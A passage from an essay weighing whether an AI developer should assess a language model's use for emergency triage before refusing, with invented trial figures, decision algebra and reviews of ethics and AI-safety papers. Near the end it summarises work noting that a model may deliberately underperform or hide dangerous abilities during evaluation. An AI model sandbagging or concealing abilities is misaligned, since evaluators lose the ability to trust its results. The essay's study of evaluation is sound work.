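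Due care depends on how much harm is possible, how much relevant information about the person the rule uses (individualisation), and how uncertain the prediction remains. More information would reduce only some of that uncertainty. Cen and Raghavan give the extreme example of deciding at birth whether to lock a child up for life because the child may one day commit murder. Even if a rule used every fact available that day, its prediction could still be far too uncertain to justify the harm.

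Individualisation can make a prediction worse. If a rule compares a patient with similar past patients, each added detail leaves fewer past patients who match. The hospital has the same difficulty, because the more exactly it specifies its case, the less of the existing evidence applies.

A decision can violate the right without being mistaken. A judge who sentenced people by flipping a coin would get some sentences correct, but the method would still be unacceptable in every case. Cen and Raghavan therefore want decision-makers to justify a rule before using it, and they also suggest a way to contest it afterwards. The affected person argues that the rule ignored relevant information or uncertainty. The decision-maker may reply that doing better would take significant resources or harm others disproportionately, and the person may then propose a workable alternative. A hospital could argue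 with a developer in the same way. If the developer objected to the cost of an assessment, the hospital could propose a cheaper trial.

But in the hospital's case, the patients hold this right, because the model would make data-driven decisions about them, and a bad one could kill. The right therefore counts against using a model that nobody has tested on similar patients, and a developer could cite it to support a refusal. Deriving a duty to assess the model from this right requires treating the model as the exception and the developer's ban as the rule. The justification doesn't transfer to a model, because Cen and Raghavan base the right on human dignity and on respect for what is particular about each person.

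### How far the comparison with people holds

Grismer and Bolster were each personally claiming a fair test, whereas any claim to have the model tested belongs to the hospital and the patients who might benefit. Human rights codes protect people from discrimination on grounds such as disability, and a software company that turns down a hospital has not discriminated against it in that way. Bolster also had a long record of driving without trouble, while the model has no record in this job.

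Unlike drivers, who each need their own road test, copies of a model version are identical, so much of what a developer learns about a model at one hospital will be true at the next. Several hospitals can share the cost of testing, which makes it harder for a developer to argue that testing is too expensive. Factors specific to each hospital, such as its staff and patients, still need checking each time.

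Identical copies also make a false pass much more serious. An examiner who wrongly passes a driver puts one more dangerous driver on the road. If a developer wrongly approves a model that fails to recognise early sepsis, the same failure will occur at every hospital that uses it, and one approval can affect millions of patients. Cen and Raghavan similarly point out that a job applicant whom one employer underrates may impress another, but an algorithm that many employers share may reject that applicant everywhere. So it is reasonable to demand stronger evidence for a model than for a driver or a single nurse, particularly before approving it for many sites at once.

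Models also change much faster than people. Bolster's eyesight had been stable for decades, so a road test would have stayed informative for years. A developer may replace a model within months, possibly before a long trial of it ends.

The parts of the reasoning that also apply to AI systems are mostly about how to judge well. Evidence of how a system does the job is more useful than knowledge of its category, and the best available evidence counts even when it is imperfect. A developer considering refusal should first consider whether safeguards would reduce the risk, and should support any complaint about cost with figures. This advice is sound whether or not the thing being assessed has rights. The strength of the obligation does not carry over, because in the human cases it came from a person's right to equal treatment. A duty on developers would have to rest on the interests of the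 people a refusal affects.

### A procedure for the hospital

An assessment of the triage model could have six steps. This procedure is a reconstruction, because nobody appears to have published one for unsupervised triage by a language model, and all its numbers are invented.

The developer and the hospital start by defining the task, which they limit to adults who walk in, and the errors they can tolerate. They count a case as an emergency if the patient dies within two days or needs intensive care, emergency surgery or other immediate treatment in that time. A dangerous error is telling such a patient to wait. They also limit false alarms, because a model that sent every patient straight to a doctor would make no dangerous errors but would be useless.

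Next, the hospital measures how well the nurses do. The department sees 200 of these patients a day, or 73,000 a year, of whom 3,650 are emergencies. The hospital follows up last year's patients and finds that nurses told 73 of the emergencies to wait, which is 2%. The rate was 4% for patients aged 80 and over and 1.5% for everyone else. The nurses sent 40 patients a day straight to a doctor. The hospital and the developer agree that the model must make dangerous errors with fewer than 1% of emergencies and send no more than 50 patients a day straight to a doctor. They set the error limit below the nurses' rate because nobody will be there to catch the model's mistakes.

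Then they test the model on past cases, which takes a few days and puts no patient at risk. The model reads last year's records and would have told the patient to wait in 15 of the 3,650 emergencies, or 0.4%. Reading a record is easier than questioning a patient, so this good result only justifies continuing the assessment, though a bad one would probably have ended it.

The next step is a shadow trial, in which the model works on real cases and its outputs are recorded and scored, but nobody acts on them. Patients answer the model's questions on a tablet, and a nurse then triages them as usual without seeing its output. The hospital has to plan for the case where the model flags an emergency that the nurse has missed, because hiding the result would protect the comparison but might let a patient die. One solution is for a doctor outside the department to check every serious disagreement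 immediately, while the study still counts the nurse's original decision. This is no longer a pure shadow trial, since the doctor may act on the model's output, but a hospital could defend it.

The trial runs for 110 days and includes 1,100 emergencies.

| Patients (invented figures) | Emergencies | Dangerous errors | Error rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 80 | 880 | 1 | 0.11% | 0.54% |
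| 80 and over | 220 | 4 | 1.8% | 4.1% |
| All | 1,100 | 5 | 0.45% | 0.95% |

The model meets the 1% standard overall, but only because most patients are under 80. For older patients the result is awkward. The model's error rate is well above 1%, yet it is less than half the nurses' rate of 4%. If the model really is better than the nurses, then refusing it for these patients leaves them with worse triage. But the upper bound is slightly above 4%, so the trial can't rule out that the model is no better. The hospital could run the trial for longer or keep nurses for this group. (It should choose which groups to compare before the trial, because anyone who searches through enough groups afterwards will find one that looks bad by chance.)

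In the supervised trial, the model's decisions start to affect patients' care. It triages patients under 80 in the daytime, and a nurse reviews each decision within a few minutes and can reverse it. The hospital pauses the trial if the model makes three dangerous errors in any batch of 100 emergencies, and it keeps enough nurses on shift to take over immediately. A model with a true error rate of 0.5% would trigger the pause in about 1 batch in 70, while one with a rate of 5% would trigger it in nearly 9 in 10. The review is only useful if the nurses check the decisions critically, and clinicians in the Kenyan study often followed the model's harmful advice. The hospital could test its nurses by occasionally inserting a wrong decision, with a second nurse ready to correct it.

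Finally, the developer decides whether to permit the use, and under what conditions. It could permit the use of this version at this hospital, for patients under 80, for six months. The permission would end early if the error rate rose or the developer changed the model. A new version would have to repeat the test on past cases and at least a short shadow trial. The review date is worth writing down, because follow-up is easy to neglect. Konrad and colleagues cite a review of 692 AI medical devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, of which only 62 had documents containing a prospective study for monitoring the device after release.

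The hospital would do most of this work because it has the patients, records and staff. The developer would have to allow the trials, keep one version of the model available for most of a year, and help interpret the results. This matches the Grismer ruling, which required the Superintendent to give Grismer an opportunity to prove himself. It also separates the decision to allow a trial from the decision to allow unsupervised triage, which a ban treats as one. Nobody relies on the model to send a patient away during a shadow trial, so the danger of unsupervised triage is a weak reason to forbid the trial. The developer would need some other reason, such as patients' privacy or the expense of keeping an old version running.

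### Autonomy earned by the hour

*ARC* (Eide and Holt, September 2026) proposes a similar scheme for robots. Its three layers are testing the AI model for physical safety, certifying the whole robot, and authorising it for a particular job. Each authorisation covers one robot, one class of task and one site. In the paper's example, a robot that delivers meals in a care home starts with a provisional authorisation and works under supervision. To earn more independence, it must complete at least 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, follow its fallback procedure (such as stopping and calling a person) at least 98% of the time, and have no unresolved incident as serious as a minor injury or near miss.

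If the robot stops meeting the conditions of its grant, the grant is suspended and the robot automatically drops one level of autonomy. Evidence from a care home does not count towards a grant in a private house. The safety test applies to the exact model version in the robot, and robots that keep learning on the job have a lower maximum level of autonomy.

Eide and Holt describe the thresholds as unvalidated proposals, and their company, Wybe Labs, wrote two of the three layers. The 400-hour period also appears too short. The limit of 0.25 interventions per 100 hours allows one intervention in that time, but with one intervention, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 1.2 per 100 hours, nearly five times the limit. Even a robot that needed no interventions would have to work for 1,200 hours to show that it met the limit.

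Hours are also a poor measure of whether a trial is long enough to reveal rare errors, and requiring a number of emergencies would work better. In the invented hospital, about 170 emergencies would arrive in 400 hours, or about 17 days. If the model handled all of them correctly, its error rate could still be almost 2%.

### Uses that nobody can try out safely

Suppose the same hospital also wants the model to sort casualties after a large explosion, when hundreds of people may arrive within an hour. The developer and the hospital can define the task, but the later steps of the assessment are much harder. The hospital has handled one such event in twenty years, so it has no reliable measure of how well its nurses do this task and few past cases to test the model on. It might be another twenty years before a shadow trial could include any patients. A supervised trial would need nurses to review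 hundreds of decisions in an hour, and if they could do that, the hospital would not need the model. Wrong decisions could also kill patients before anyone corrected them.

A drill with actors would provide some evidence, and the Supreme Court of Canada was right that examiners can often make a dangerous test safer. But actors follow a script, so the developer would have to assume that real casualties would resemble them. That assumption is much harder to check than a driver's ability to change lanes with limited vision.

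For uses with no plausible means of verification, Konrad and colleagues would not authorise autonomous use but would still allow the model to advise a named person who makes the decision. ARC similarly has no route to full autonomy, because Eide and Holt think the available evidence cannot support it. ARC also sets fixed limits on some tasks regardless of the robot's record. For example, a robot that physically assists people must always have live supervision, and one that takes part in clinical procedures can only be an instrument of the staff.

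These limits apply to a whole class, though they appear in schemes designed around individual cases. They are easier to defend than a ban that a developer adopts without investigating, because in these cases an assessment could not tell a good model from a bad one. They are also consistent with the Grismer ruling, under which an authority may keep a standard that excludes everyone if individual testing is impossible or too dangerous. The developer could refuse the explosion plan on this ground and still let the hospital run a shadow trial in its ordinary waiting room.

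## Whether refusing without testing wrongs those who would have benefited

Suppose the developer refuses the hospital even a shadow trial and tests nothing. If the model would in fact have triaged well, some patients will sit for hours with an emergency that it would have caught, and one can argue that the developer has wronged them. Nobody seems to have set this argument out in full, but debates in medical ethics supply its parts:

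1. Withholding a useful system can wrong the people it would have helped.
2. The developer can't know whether its model is useful for triage without testing it.
3. The developer can afford to test it.
4. So a developer that refuses without testing is to blame for the omission.

The conclusion also depends on an unstated principle that people who can easily find out whether someone needs their help ought to find out. A walker who hears what may be a child's cry from a frozen pond should go and look. If the noise came from a fox, a walker who kept going was careless but wronged nobody. Likewise, if the model would have been bad at triage, the refusal wronged no patient, even if the developer made it carelessly.

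### Harming people and not helping them

One objection is that a refusal harms nobody. If the nurse tells a patient to wait, the patient is no worse off than if the model had never existed, and most people think it is worse to injure someone than to fail to help. In *Two Reasons for Subjecting Medical AI Systems to Lower Standards than Humans*, Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023) simplify their argument by treating the withholding of a more accurate diagnostic tool as a harm, but they concede that "withholding a benefit" may be the better description.

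Medical ethics also includes non-maleficence, the duty not to harm patients. According to *Implications of Large Language Models for Clinical Practice*, this duty might require doctors to keep language models out of patient care if the models have a non-negligible chance of causing harm and worsening outcomes. But nearly everything in an emergency department carries some chance of harm. In the invented hospital, the nurses told 2% of patients with emergencies to wait, so a rule against any non-negligible chance of harm would exclude the nurses too. The principle is usable only if we compare the model with the care patients would otherwise get.

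Failing to help can also be seriously wrong. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London who invented obstetric forceps in the early 1600s. Forceps could save mothers and babies in difficult births, but the family kept them secret for more than three generations to protect its business. Doctors adopted forceps widely only after a Flemish surgeon demonstrated his own version in 1723. Few people would excuse the Chamberlens on the grounds that they only failed to help.

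Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, who work at Google DeepMind, rely on the fairly modest principle that someone who can do something extraordinarily good at little cost to themselves ought to do it. Critics may object that advanced AI is very expensive to build. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that the cost should be small relative to the benefit, though they acknowledge that others think the absolute cost always matters. In the hospital's case, the model already exists, so the relevant cost is that of testing and supporting one more use.

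The Chamberlens, however, knew that their forceps worked. Their story supports a duty to share a proven benefit, but the developer doesn't know whether it has a benefit to share.

### Whether a company owes anyone its product

A developer with a duty to share the benefits of AI may still owe this hospital nothing. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, but they describe this claim as "largely *mechanism agnostic*", so a company might meet it through cheap products, free access or a share of its profits. They also discuss a common view of human rights on which duties to help are imperfect, meaning that a company must do its fair share but can choose how. A developer that subsidised medical tools in poor countries could do its share and still refuse the hospital.

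The right to health seems to offer a more direct argument that refusing wrongs those who would have benefited. Prince, Ong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Medical artificial intelligence and the right to health* that this right can require access to medical AI, and they list emergency triage among the uses that could make care more efficient. But the duties they derive fall on states. A state should invest in such systems when it can afford them and the evidence shows that they improve health. It also may not exclude beneficial systems because of their risks without weighing the benefits. Nobody has a right to a specific model, any more than to a specific brand of paracetamol.

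This requirement to weigh benefits before excluding a system resembles a duty to assess. One could extend it to developers by arguing that when a few companies control the best models, their terms of use affect patients much as regulation does. This argument goes beyond what Prince and colleagues claim, and its strength depends on which other models are available. One company's refusal does little harm to patients if the hospital can get an equally good model elsewhere. But if every developer with a capable model has the same ban, nobody will test unsupervised triage, and patients will lose whatever benefit it could have brought.

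Patients have a more urgent claim on a developer where there are hardly any doctors or nurses. In an opinion piece, *When Does NOT Using AI in LMIC Healthcare Become Unethical?* (2025), Vota argues that withholding generative AI from health systems in low- and middle-income countries will soon be as indefensible as denying any other life-saving treatment, because many patients there must choose between care with AI and no care at all. If so, the model has to be better than no care, which is a much lower standard than being better than a trained nurse. It could still fail to meet that standard if, for example, its reassurance kept someone at home who would otherwise have travelled to a distant hospital. Vota also limits the claim to AI that demonstrably outperforms the available alternatives, so this argument also depends on evidence of how well the model performs.

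### Benefits that nobody has measured

A developer sometimes knows a good deal without running a new test. If a model does badly in conversations with simulated patients, as the models in Srirag and colleagues' study did, its developer has good reason to doubt that it would do well with real ones. The developer could refuse on that evidence, but would then owe the hospital an honest account of how indirect the evidence was.

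The complaint against a developer for refusing is weaker when nobody can tell whether its model is useful, because the only loss anyone can point to is patients' chance of a benefit. That chance may be worth a lot, but medical ethicists have mostly written about systems whose benefits they assume.

Vandersluis and Savulescu (2024), in *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare*, consider medical algorithms that work well for most patients but badly or unpredictably for groups on which there is little data. A developer can delay release until the algorithm works for everyone, release it to everyone immediately, or release it only to the groups it serves well.

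Vandersluis and Savulescu defend selective deployment with the example of a Cambridge algorithm that uses the records of almost a million women to predict how women with breast cancer will respond to different treatments. The researchers left out men, who make up about 1 in 100 patients with the disease and differ enough biologically that data on women is a poor guide to their cases. Vandersluis and Savulescu approve because the exclusion made no man worse off, including men might have harmed them, and a delay would have denied urgent help to a great many women. They think it would have been unethical to make those women wait, so on their view withholding a system can wrong people.

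Vandersluis and Savulescu's harder case is DermAssist, a Google app for identifying skin conditions. Only 46 of its 16,530 training samples, and 1 of the 4,146 used for validation, came from people with the darkest skin type. If the app helped light-skinned people with melanoma but harmed dark-skinned ones, they would release it only to light-skinned people, tell dark-skinned people why they were left out, and urgently gather the missing data. If the app mostly gave dark-skinned users false alarms but still led more of them to effective treatment, they would release it to everybody, with separate accuracy figures for each group. If nobody could reliably keep the app away from the people it harmed, they would delay its release.

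In the hypothetical hospital, Vandersluis and Savulescu's reasoning would support permitting the model for patients under 80 without waiting for better results in older patients. The case for older patients is less clear because the trial was too small to show whether the model beat the nurses. Both conclusions depend on someone having measured the model's performance in each group. Their argument for releasing DermAssist depends on its benefit to light-skinned patients, which they describe as "at present postulated, but not proven".

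Vandersluis and Savulescu come closest to a duty to assess when they describe what should follow an exclusion. They say the excluded patients deserve to know the reasons and when to expect a change, and the developer should collect more data about them, even at a higher cost per person. This is a good but imperfect precedent for refusing a use and then looking for the evidence. Unfairness between groups of patients is a large part of what they want to correct, and a developer that turns the hospital away entirely isn't favouring one group over another.

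### Whether AI must do better than a nurse

Whether a model counts as useful depends on the standard. The invented hospital set the model's limit for dangerous errors at 1%, half its nurses' rate. A model with an error rate of 1.5% would fail this standard but still be better than the nurses. Over the hospital's 3,650 emergencies a year, the nurses would tell about 18 more emergency patients to wait than the model would.

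Mainz and colleagues think it can be right to accept an AI system that is less accurate than people. They would compare it with the best human reasonably available for the job, who in practice is often the person the system would replace. A cheaper system may free money that saves more lives elsewhere, though they add that money saved on detecting cancer shouldn't go towards curing mild headaches. A faster system may help patients in time even if it makes more mistakes.

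Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, illustrates the value of speed. In an invented example, clinicians get 90 of 100 diagnoses right and an AI system gets 80 right. The clinicians miss 5 cases of sepsis and recognise another 10 too late, and all 15 patients die. The AI system misses 10 cases, and those patients die, but it detects the others hours earlier and all of those patients survive. The argument for the AI system works only if delay is very dangerous and unnecessary treatment does little harm, as with antibiotics and fluids for one patient.

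Triage partly fits, because a model could question every patient at the door at once, while a nurse sees them one by one, and moving a patient up the queue unnecessarily does limited harm. But a patient whom the model wrongly tells to wait gains nothing from the faster answer.

A developer can demand strong evidence of a model's error rate and still accept a rate no better than the nurses'. Mainz and colleagues argue about which rate is acceptable and assume that someone has measured it, so they give a developer a reason to accept a higher rate, but not to skip the test.

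### Mistakes that people notice

We have some reason to distrust a developer's own judgement that a use isn't worth testing. Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, show how an organisation can have good reasons of its own to decline a system that helps patients. They count two kinds of case in which using AI changes the decision. A counterfactual hit is a correct decision that someone would have got wrong without the AI, and a counterfactual miss is a wrong decision that they would have got right without it.

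The main example is a clinic that uses AI to help read scans for cancer. In this illustration, 200 of 1,000 patients have cancer. Clinicians working alone find 145 of these cancers. With the AI, they find 160 and raise fewer false alarms. The AI leads them to find 25 cancers they would otherwise have missed, and to miss 10 they would otherwise have found. A missed cancer usually leads to a review, so the clinic discovers 80% of these misses. Hardly anyone reviews a correct diagnosis, so it discovers only 1% of the cases where the AI helped.

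Lehner and Yeo then score the results, giving 1 for a correct all-clear and −10 for a missed cancer. The average patient's result scores 0.18 without AI and 0.40 with it. But each discovered miss also brings the clinic blame and perhaps a lawsuit, which they score at −30. Once they include this, using AI scores about 0.15 for the clinic, slightly less than not using it. They conclude that the clinic would be wise to decline a system that clearly benefits its patients.

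Lehner and Yeo see the same pattern in the end of Cruise, General Motors' self-driving taxi service. In September 2023, a comparison published on Cruise's own blog found that its taxis caused 94% fewer accidents than human drivers providing a similar service. About a week later, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi stopped, then pulled over and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet. California withdrew the company's licence, and General Motors later ended the project. In their account, the overall safety figures seem to have played little part in the decision.

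A developer deciding about triage faces similar incentives. Newspapers will report on a patient who dies after the model tells them to wait, but nobody will identify the patients an unused model would have saved. This suggests that the developer's interests can conflict with the patients', so the developer's reluctance is weak evidence that patients are better off without the model. It doesn't show that developers refuse too often, because Lehner and Yeo deal with systems already known to improve outcomes, and their result depends on the numbers they chose.

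Lehner and Yeo also find that how people use a system can remove much of the conflict. In one simulation, both patients and the clinic benefit when clinicians accept the AI's confident cancer findings but never its all-clears. The hospital could similarly let the model move patients up the queue but never down. A developer that considered only the original request would miss this much safer use.

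### What testing costs

Whether testing is affordable depends on who pays. Vandersluis and Savulescu contrast the Cambridge researchers, who had a small budget, with Google, which was worth $1.5 trillion and could presumably have paid for more representative data. Most large AI developers, like Google, could presumably afford at least a trial at one hospital.

*Assessing the potential of HTA to inform resource allocation decisions* points out in a discussion of Malawi that research means giving up some health as well as money, because it uses resources that could have gone to health care. A trial takes up the time of nurses and doctors. It therefore takes the most away from patients in the places where a shortage of staff makes the claim to AI most urgent.

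People can die while waiting for test results, but researchers can estimate how many and compare that loss with the benefit of testing. *Putting the substance in substantial evidence* gives an example in which two years of research into a new treatment lead to better decisions that save about 435 years of good health. The delay loses about 127 years, for a net gain of about 308. A developer that refuses a use without testing also imposes a delay, but learns nothing that could improve decisions.

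Delaying a new treatment is harmful only if it is probably better than the old one. *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data* describes a decision known as "only in research", in which a health system withholds approval until it has more data. This can make sense even for a technology that isn't expected to improve health, if the data would be valuable enough. Choosing to run a shadow trial at the hospital would be a decision of this kind.

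### When testing first is worthwhile

A test can also cause harm by passing a bad model. The developer therefore has to weigh the chance of finding a good model against the chance of passing a bad one, and can do this with simple algebra.

Let p be the chance, on the evidence so far, that the model is good enough for triage. Using a good model brings a benefit B, and using a bad one brings a loss L, both relative to keeping the nurses. The developer's first two options are easy to value. Refusing is worth 0. Deploying the model untested is worth

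pB − (1 − p)L.

The third option is to test the model and deploy it only if it passes. A good model passes with probability s, the true-pass rate, and a bad one passes with probability f, the false-pass rate. The test costs c. A good model passes with overall probability ps and brings B, while a bad one passes with overall probability (1 − p)f and brings −L. If the model fails, the hospital keeps its nurses and nothing changes. Testing is therefore worth psB − (1 − p)fL − c, and it beats refusing if

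psB − (1 − p)fL > c.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 0.5 chance of being good (p), a good model does 10 units of good (B), a bad one does 100 units of harm (L), and a good model has a 0.8 chance of passing the test (s). Deploying the model untested is worth 5 − 50 = −45, so the developer is right not to do it. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) likewise holds that the default should be not to deploy an opaque system without a clear improvement. Testing the model, and deploying it only if it passes, is worth 4 − 50f before costs, where f is the chance that a bad model passes. That is 1.5 if f is 0.05, zero if f is 0.08, and −1 if f is 0.10.

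So a test that wrongly clears 1 bad model in 20 is worth running if it costs less than 1.5. A test that wrongly clears 1 in 10 is worse than no test, though either error rate might look acceptable in a company's report.

The break-even point depends heavily on the developer's initial confidence. In the table, the other numbers stay the same and the test is assumed to be free.

| Chance that the model is good enough | Value of deploying untested | Break-even false-pass rate |
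|---|---|---|
| 10% | −89 | 0.9% |
| 50% | −45 | 8% |
| 90% | −1 | 72% |

If the developer is already 90% confident, it should still not deploy the model untested, but even a poor test would be better than refusing. A duty to assess is therefore much more plausible for a promising model than for one that is unlikely to work. The break-even rate also depends on the size of the loss, L. If the model could only move patients up the queue and L fell to 20, the break-even rate at 50% confidence would rise from 8% to 40%.

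Doctors reason the same way about patients. *The threshold model revisited* describes the case where no further test is available, in which a doctor should treat a patient only if the disease is probable enough. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* adds an imperfect test, which creates two thresholds. The doctor should rule out the disease without testing if its probability is below the lower threshold, and treat without testing if it is above the upper one. With a free test and a false-pass rate of 0.05, the developer's thresholds are about 38% and 98%. By this calculation, a developer that thinks the model has less than a 38% chance of being good enough does nothing wrong by refusing without testing.

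The free test is worth −1 because the calculation assumes that the developer deploys any model that passes. With a false-pass rate of 0.10, a model that passes has an 89% chance of being good. Since a bad model does ten times as much damage as a good one does good, deployment is worthwhile only if that chance is above 91%. A rational developer would therefore ignore the pass and go on refusing, so the test would be worth 0. This is consistent with a theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967, cited in *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025), which says that under certain conditions free evidence can't lower a rational agent's expected utility. But a developer that has told a hospital its model passed may find it hard to keep refusing, and in that case −1 is a realistic value.

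### A test of unknown quality

The developer can do this calculation only if it knows the false-pass rate f, which is how often the test clears bad models. A validated test comes with evidence about that rate. With an unvalidated test, f is unknown, so the developer can't tell whether testing is worth 1.5 or −1. The argument for a duty to assess is therefore weakest when no validated test exists, which is when the duty is supposed to apply.

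Guessing f doesn't help much. The value of testing falls linearly as f rises, so only the developer's average estimate of f matters, and that average is higher when the developer can't rule out high values. If f is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.2, the average is 0.10 and testing is worth −1. If the range is 0 to 0.5, the average is 0.25 and testing is worth −8.5.

*When Ignorance is Bliss* (2014) describes a more extreme version of the problem. Suppose someone knows the probability of an event, then sees a signal without knowing how it relates to the event. If they allow for every possible relationship, they end up with no idea of the probability, whatever the signal was. They would often have done better to ignore it. Similarly, a developer with good reason to think its model isn't ready could abandon that judgment after the model passes a test that nobody understands.

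### Trials that lead to no deployment

The loss L arises only if someone acts on a false pass. If the developer and the hospital agree beforehand that no result will lead directly to deployment, the term (1 − p)fL disappears, leaving only the cost of the trial. Evaluators can still learn f from such a trial.

A developer should sometimes study a test that it would be wrong to rely on now. Suppose the test's false-pass rate is either 0.02 or 0.18, with equal probability. The average is 0.10, so relying on the test now would be worth −1 and the developer should refuse. If the developer first runs a study that reveals the rate, it can use the test when the rate is 0.02, which is worth 3. When the rate is 0.18, using the test would be worth −5, so the developer refuses and gets 0. The average is 1.5, so the study is worth running if the resources it uses are worth less than that.

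For a shadow trial on real patients, the hospital can calculate much of f in advance. If the model must get through 300 emergencies without a dangerous error, a model that makes such errors 2% of the time, as the nurses do, would pass with probability 0.98³⁰⁰, or about 0.2%. A model with an error rate of 1% would pass about 5% of the time. Both figures are below the break-even rate of 8%. A very good model, with an error rate of 0.1%, would pass about 74% of the time. f remains somewhat uncertain because the trial may not match later use.

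It is harder to find the false-pass rate of a cheaper test, such as conversations with simulated patients. Evaluators would have to put many models through both the simulation and a trial on real patients, and count how often a model that failed with real patients had passed the simulation. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 8%, they would need 36 inadequate models, and the simulation would have to fail every one. Some of these could be older models, but models from the same company tend to share weaknesses and so are not fully independent.

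*Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* states the usual medical rule that a test is useful only if the result is likely to influence how doctors manage the patient. A shadow trial doesn't affect decisions while it runs, but it can satisfy this rule by influencing a later decision, such as whether to begin a supervised trial. If no result would change the developer's mind, the trial would be pointless and the developer should say so at the start.

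Lehner and Yeo's work suggests a further benefit of trials like this. They discuss COMPAS, an algorithm that predicts reoffending and informs parole decisions in the United States. If a better algorithm replaced it, the public would hear about serious crimes committed by parolees the new algorithm had cleared, but not about the crimes it had prevented. Lehner and Yeo propose running both algorithms side by side, so that the old one's mistakes also become visible. A shadow trial runs the model alongside the nurses in the same way, so whenever the model identifies an emergency in a patient whom a nurse has told to wait, the hospital has a record of someone the model would have helped.

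## Whether the burden of proof lies only on those who want to deploy

A burden of proof decides which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive. The dominant view in writing on AI safety puts it on whoever wants to deploy, so the developer has to show that its model is safe. A developer that would rather not run a shadow trial could use this view to refuse the hospital's request, on the grounds that nobody has shown that the model can triage safely.

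### Ignorance as a reason not to deploy

In *Reframing the burden of proof*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Akash (2023) objected that some evaluators treated a model as safe unless they found evidence of danger. Akash wanted companies to provide evidence of safety and a government body to review it, for three reasons. A disaster could permanently destroy or disempower humanity, while caution would only delay the benefits of safe AI. Tests may never reliably detect every dangerous ability, partly because a model might hide some. Developers also have more money, expertise and access than outside evaluators, as do drug companies, which must run trials themselves before they can sell a drug.

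These reasons apply unevenly to the hospital. The first is much weaker there, because patients can die whichever way the developer decides. The second is mainly about hidden dangers, whereas a hospital can count missed emergencies. The third applies, but it also supports the hospital's case. If developers should produce the evidence because they know most about their models, they are well placed to help produce it when a customer asks. Akash doesn't discuss what a developer owes when it refuses, and the comparison with drugs doesn't settle that either, since it concerns drugs that a company wants to sell.

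*Affirmative safety* (2024) asks for evidence that risks stay below thresholds set by a regulator, rather than proof that a model is safe. Nobody can prove that, so a literal demand for proof would ban nearly every model. The paper's precedents come from industries such as nuclear power, where US reactor designers must show that core damage would happen less than once in 10,000 years. For AI-enabled biological weapons, the paper gives 1 in 100,000 as an illustrative threshold.

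This approach also treats poor understanding as a risk in itself. *Affirmative safety* quotes the physicist Richard Feynman on the Challenger space shuttle, which broke apart in 1986. Hot gas had eroded the seals on earlier flights in a way nobody fully understood, and Feynman warned that surviving those flights was no guarantee for the next one. By the same reasoning, a few weeks of good triage wouldn't reassure anyone who couldn't explain the model's odd mistakes. A threshold at least gives the hospital a target, but *Affirmative safety* doesn't oblige anyone to try to meet it.

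Some developers now work partly in this way. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company writes safety cases, which are arguments from evidence that a model is safe, and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use and again before release. OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, OpenAI's head of safety systems explains that the model fell slightly short on staying within its authorisation and on how it told users about its work. OpenAI had looked for evidence and gave a reason, so this case is not a precedent for refusing a use that nobody has tested.

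*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay on the fast.ai website, disputes the dominant view. It warns that rules meant to make the models themselves safe could concentrate power disastrously and might be impossible to undo. The essay distinguishes such rules from rules about how people use models. The hospital's request concerns a use, so someone who shares this worry can still want evidence before a model triages patients.

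### The assumptions behind a test

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) extends the burden of proof to the tests themselves. Developers often give a model tasks that stand in for dangerous ones, and if it can't do them, they infer that it is safe to deploy. For an existing model, this inference depends on three assumptions, which the paper assesses separately for people misusing the model and for the model causing harm on its own.

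| Assumption | Misuse by people | Harm by a model acting on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators have considered every route to harm | Perhaps justifiable, though hard if the attacker is a state | Much harder, because a model may notice routes that people miss |
| The test tasks are a good stand-in for the dangerous task | Perhaps justifiable with expert knowledge | Unclear how to justify, because a model may succeed in an inhuman way |
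| Evaluators have drawn out the model's full ability | Perhaps justifiable if evaluators get better access than users | Unclear how to justify, because a model may underperform deliberately |

Predicting whether future models will be dangerous requires seven assumptions, three of which are versions of those in the table. Evaluators look for precursors, milder abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones. The fourth assumption is that a model needs the precursors before it can gain the dangerous ability. The fifth is that getting from the precursors to the dangerous ability would take enough added computing power for someone to notice the precursors first. Barnett and Thiergart think nobody can rigorously justify either of these at present. They are more hopeful about the sixth, that evaluators are tracking everything that makes models more capable, provided developers report honestly.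 The seventh is that evaluators can turn all this into accurate forecasts, which they have no track record of doing yet.

Barnett and Thiergart want regulation to make developers publish and justify their assumptions, with outside experts reviewing the justifications. They argue that development and certain deployments should stop if tests reveal too much danger, or if the developer doesn't publish its assumptions or can't justify them. For high-risk systems, they would require the assumptions to hold with very high probability.

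This is a strict burden of proof, and many current tests would fail it. Yet Barnett and Thiergart add that evaluations "should likely be performed even if the assumptions cannot be justified", because the results are still informative, though developers shouldn't cite them as evidence of safety. Their argument therefore doesn't support refusing to test because no validated test exists. They don't discuss justifying a refusal, though, and they are concerned with dangerous abilities, not with useful ones that a customer wants.

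Their list would also need changes before it could apply to triage. A test can show that a model lacks a dangerous ability only if success on the test is *necessary* for success on the dangerous task, so that a model that fails the test can't do the task. The hospital needs success on the test to be *sufficient* for success with patients. If a model does well with simulated patients but badly with real ones, success on the test isn't sufficient, though it could still be necessary.

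### Tools presumed illegitimate

Researchers who study algorithmic decisions, Raji, Kumar and colleagues, reached a similar view in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) after reviewing 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of an AI or data-driven system reportedly caused harm. They object to the common assumption that such systems basically work and only need to become fairer or safer.

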